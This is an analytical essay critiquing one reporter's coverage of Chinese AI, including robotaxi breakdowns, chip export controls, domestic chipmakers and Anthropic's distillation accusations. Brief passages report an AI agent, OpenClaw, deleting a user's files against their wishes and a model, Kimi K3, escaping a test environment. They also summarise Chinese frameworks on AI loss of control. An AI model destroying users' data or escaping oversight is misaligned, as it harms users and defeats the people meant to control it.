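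The headline and opening leave out that Alibaba, the newspaper's owner, is Apple's partner for AI features on iPhones in China. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership in February 2025. Alibaba therefore stood to gain from an approved launch and had some reason to worry about a botched one.

The other failure came that evening in Wuhan, where many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, stranding passengers for hours on busy highways. Jiang reported that calls to the traffic police had surged from 8.57pm, which shows when the breakdown began without relying on Baidu. The headline was about riders and safety, but his first sentence turned to the damage to Baidu's plans to expand abroad. He might have asked instead why the cars had no safe way to leave the road, since stopping when something goes wrong is safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a highway.

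The rules on generative AI have little to do with this case, because transport and industry officials regulate driverless cars separately. The only penalty for a company in the 50 sampled reports was a 26 million yuan fine for a unit of Kuaishou, the short-video company, over seven breaches in its live-streamed shopping business. Jiang's reports from these months show officials warning about AI, subsidising it and writing standards for it, but not punishing anyone over it.

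### The risks he covers and the ones he does not

The dangers in the sample are mostly practical, such as people losing files, exposing private data, leaving a computer open to attackers or getting stuck in a car on a highway. Jiang also covered fears about jobs, writing on 12 April about Colleague Skill, an open-source project that supposedly turned a person's abilities into reusable instructions for AI. It spread as a meme among young Chinese workers who feared for their jobs, with "skills" said to capture Steve Jobs, the Buddha and ordinary office staff. Jiang treated the fear as real but had some doubt about the technology, which the headline called a "supposed ability harvester".

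In February, Jiang wrote that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model "blurred the boundary between AI content and reality". He presented this as a selling point in an article with a headline about a stock rally, but the description would also fit a tool for making deepfakes.

No headline or opening in the sample deals with chatbot censorship, although content rules are central to Chinese AI regulation. None deals with the use of AI to make weapons or with AI escaping human control. The closest is a February report on share prices, written with Vincent Chow, which opened with an American entrepreneur's essay on how disruptive AI was about to become. The reporters called human-like artificial general intelligence "still theoretical".

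The state shares some of this emphasis. In July 2026, Jiang's colleague Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that an institute under the industry ministry was recruiting companies to help build a test for AI models. The test would score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The security standard that companies already use for their CAC assessments also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the institute probably adopted that list. The list includes political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, but not the risk of a model resisting its operators.

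The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report from September, traced Chinese officials' writing about this risk to a safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. According to the framework, nobody could rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A second version, released a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". The following month Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, a company Jiang had often covered, got out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute.

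Most of these events came after the sample ends in April, and Reuters was covering a news event, the warnings from researchers at Anthropic. A reporter who files more than four stories a week will usually write about what has just happened. But the two frameworks were already public when OpenClaw emptied Guo's drive. The May guidelines on agents later listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, The Straits Times reported. Guo's accident was a small example of that problem. Jiang had found a good case of an AI acting against its user's wishes, but in the headline and opening he presented it as a story about a craze and the security fears around it.

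## Reports on chips, computing power and the rivalry with the United States

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks, so the chips they can get limit the size of their models and how often they can release new ones. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, which makes it harder for China to produce its own.

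### From selling chips to renting them out

The US export controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, closed several loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). In January 2026 it loosened one restriction. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register capped a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it shipped to American customers, and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

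Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 31 May BIS said in guidance that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was somewhere else (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But the guidance did not make genuine data centre operators stop using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026), and a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned.

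A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for V3, and each has the same score as an H100, so that cluster would be at 2.7 times the limit. With only 760 chips, the main training run would have taken nearly five months instead of about two.

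Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing controls. It is also meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to the text of the rule quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

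Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post and has a direct interest in the overseas rule, so the newspaper's reports on the rule are partly about its owner's supply of computing power. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

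The 50-report sample falls between the January loosening and the May guidance, and none of its headlines is about an American rule on chip exports. In those months, Jiang covered the subject by reporting on Chinese companies that sell alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

### Four reports on Chinese chips

Between late January and the end of March, Jiang wrote four reports on Chinese chip designers, the last of them with Ann Cao:

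| Company | Date of report | What the report was about | Where the claim came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 28 January | Its processors do not have a security flaw found in AMD's | Analysts |
| Kunlunxin, owned by Baidu | 26 February | Its chips were a bright spot in a poor quarter for Baidu | Baidu's chief executive |
| Cambricon | 27 February | A 2025 profit of 2.06 billion yuan (US$301 million), its first for a full year since it listed in 2020 | Stock exchange filing |
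| Biren | 30 March | Revenue up 207.2 per cent to 1.03 billion yuan (US$149 million), but still a loss | First annual results since listing |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 30 March | Revenue at least doubled, but still a loss | First annual results since listing |

The company results are the best evidence here, since a listed company can get into serious trouble for misstating them. Jiang and Cao reported Biren's results well, comparing its revenue with the 954.5 million yuan that analysts had expected and giving the losses as well as the growth in the headline. Jiang's Cambricon report was less precise. Its headline used the safer phrase "sales jump", but its opening credited Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX with "stellar earnings" while giving a profit only for Cambricon.

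The Kunlunxin report relies on remarks that Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, made to investors after a weak quarter. He called the chips "stable" and "high-performance" and was proud that the market increasingly recognised their value. Jiang wrote that Li had "touted" the chips, which alerts readers that this is a sales pitch. The report's opening includes no sales figure or test result to compare with Li's claims.

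Hygon is an odd example of Chinese self-reliance because it developed its processors under licence from AMD, an American company, using AMD's Zen design. Hygon's chips may avoid AMD's flaw because its engineers improved the design, or because they left out the part with the problem. Either way, the absence of one flaw is little evidence that a chip is secure in general. Hygon's chips are also central processors, which do the general work of a computer. Developers train large models mostly on the other kind of chip in the table, where Nvidia dominates.

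### What the sales figures can show

Three of the four reports give the same explanation near the top, China's push for technological self-sufficiency. Jiang attributed Cambricon's results to demand "amid Beijing's tech-sufficiency push", wrote that Biren's came amid an "accelerated push for chip self-sufficiency", and described Hygon's escape from the flaw as part of a "self-reliance drive". This wording is as typical of the newspaper as it is of Jiang. Cao's 1 April report on the chipmaker Nexchip, in the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence* feed, uses nearly the same words.

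The explanation is true but incomplete. The Chinese government does want companies to use domestic chips, but the US government had also shut out much of the competition, which none of the three openings mentions. The results of Cambricon, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are for 2025, when American officials still expected to refuse licences for chips like the H200. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips will buy something else, even if it is slower or harder to program. The sales therefore show that Chinese demand for computing power is strong and that customers will accept domestic chips, but not how many would choose them if they could freely buy Nvidia's.

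They also don't show how well the chips work. To judge that, readers would need to know how long each chip takes to train the same model, how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, how often it fails and how much existing software runs on it. In the openings, Cambricon is a "local alternative" to Nvidia and the two Shanghai companies are "potential alternatives", but there is no such comparison. The openings also give little sense of scale. Biren's 207.2 per cent growth started from only about 335 million yuan, and Nvidia, with annual sales of more than US$200 billion, takes in Biren's entire 2025 revenue in under seven hours.

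Better evidence came in November, when the new American rule threatened the supply of rented Nvidia chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. If Chinese chips could fully replace foreign ones, the loss would not delay Moonshot so much. The problem could be the number of Chinese chips as much as their quality, and Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case. But one of China's best developers still seems to depend on American hardware after several years of the self-sufficiency push.

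### Plans from Beijing

Jiang also covered the government's response, mostly from official documents. On 5 March he and Wency Chen wrote about the annual work report, in which the government urged state-owned companies to open their businesses to new technologies and promised funding. On 10 March he wrote about the draft of the 15th five-year plan, China's main statement of economic policy. It proposed "moderately proactive" building of infrastructure for AI, telecommunications and satellite internet, and planning green energy and computing together.

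Jiang's headline described the plan as part of a "tech race with US", and he wrote in his opening that it would "solidify" China's advantage in infrastructure. That makes sense for electricity, which China has been adding quickly and American data centres often struggle to get. The claim is hard to accept for computing power, because five weeks later Jiang reported on roughly US$2 trillion worth of data centre projects in the United States.

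On 3 April, Jiang reported that China's government planned an "inclusive computing service network" to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. He also reported a surge in demand and a new round of price rises by Chinese providers. That context is useful because rising prices suggest that computing power was scarce. A week earlier, he had reported on how much OpenClaw was adding to demand. A network can put idle chips to use, and subsidies can cut a small company's bill. But if most of the chips are already busy, cheaper access for some customers means higher prices or longer waits for others. Jiang doesn't say in the report's opening how much new capacity the government intended to add.

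In an interview on 4 March, Wang Jian told Jiang and two colleagues that China had the "resources and responsibility" to make AI more accessible around the world, while countries such as the United States increasingly acted in their own interests. The opening describes Wang as a prominent AI scholar and the director of Zhejiang Lab. Neither the headline nor the opening mentions that he also founded Alibaba Cloud, which sells AI and computing abroad and could gain from the wider access he recommended.

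### What China earns from American data centres

On 14 April Jiang drew on research by the consultancy Oxford Economics to report that China was "quietly" profiting from the American AI boom despite Washington's restrictions. The consultancy valued American data centre projects, planned or under way, at roughly US$2 trillion, and estimated that equipment such as semiconductors and servers made up as much as three-quarters of the cost. By this account, China gained because the spending spread through technology supply chains across Asia.

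The two figures in the opening measure American spending. Together they include up to US$1.5 trillion for equipment, but they don't show how much of that reaches Chinese companies, which is what the headline is about. A server may contain a Taiwanese-made processor and Korean memory as well as Chinese circuit boards and cables, and the expensive parts are mostly not Chinese. Some of the planned projects may also never go ahead. The figures don't support the word "profits" either, because a supplier can sell a lot and still earn little.

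The "despite" in the headline could also mislead readers. Export controls limit what American companies sell to China. They were never meant to stop China from selling parts to American data centres, so strong Chinese exports would not mean that the controls had failed. Other American measures do target Chinese sales. Three weeks earlier, Jiang had covered one of them, a protectionist move by the Federal Communications Commission to ban imports of new consumer routers. His headline described it as a ban on Chinese routers, but he correctly wrote in his first sentence that it applied to foreign-made ones. It would therefore also cover routers that an American brand builds in Vietnam.

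Several of his other reports on the rivalry begin with an official's words. The 22 February report opens with President Trump's accusation that Taiwan stole the American chip business, and the 8 March report with China's commerce ministry blaming "the Dutch side" in a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Jiang attributed both statements clearly. But a quotation from one party is a weak basis for a report on a dispute, and the Nexperia opening contains only the ministry's account.

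### Anthropic's charge against three Chinese companies

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train V3, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's models.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Vincent Chow and Jiang reported the next day that, according to Anthropic's blog post, the three companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

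Sixteen million exchanges contain little text compared with a model's main training data. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation is valuable because developers need a smaller number of very good examples in the last stages of training, such as worked solutions to hard problems, and a stronger model can supply them much more cheaply than human experts.

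Chow and Jiang rightly attributed the numbers to Anthropic throughout, because outsiders cannot check its account records and it competes with the companies it accused. But the opening gives one total for all three companies, so readers cannot tell whether they were equally involved. It also includes no reply from any of them.

The report's framing is more debatable. In the headline, the charges "expose" a "grey area" in AI training, and the first sentence cites an analyst's view that they had revealed a widely used method and started a debate about its limits. The law on this method is unsettled, and developers disagree about whether a company that trained its own models on other people's writing can object when someone trains on its models' answers. But Anthropic also accused the three companies of using fake accounts, which is hardly a grey area. If the charge was true, they deceived a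 supplier to get a service it did not want to sell them. By moving so quickly to the common technique, Jiang and Chow made the accusation look more like a disagreement over industry norms than Anthropic had intended. Chow's name comes first on the report, so the choice may have been his.

OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation during 2026, and by November these were slowing Chinese developers down, The Business Times reported. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. It missed the date partly because of the defences, according to one unnamed person, who also thought the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described distillation and overseas computing as tactics Chinese companies had long relied on.

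Zhipu was not among the three companies that Anthropic named in February, so the delay does not confirm that charge. But it does suggest that answers from American models had become important to Chinese developers in general, which the "grey area" report had only hinted at with the words "widely used". The effect may be temporary, though. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

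Jiang reported on Anthropic again on 2 April, after an employee accidentally published source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in a software package. He began with the irony that Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation" less than a year before, then described a "frenzy" among Chinese developers over the code. The irony was fair and made a good opening, but programmers everywhere could download the package, so the leak was a story about China mainly because Jiang framed it that way.
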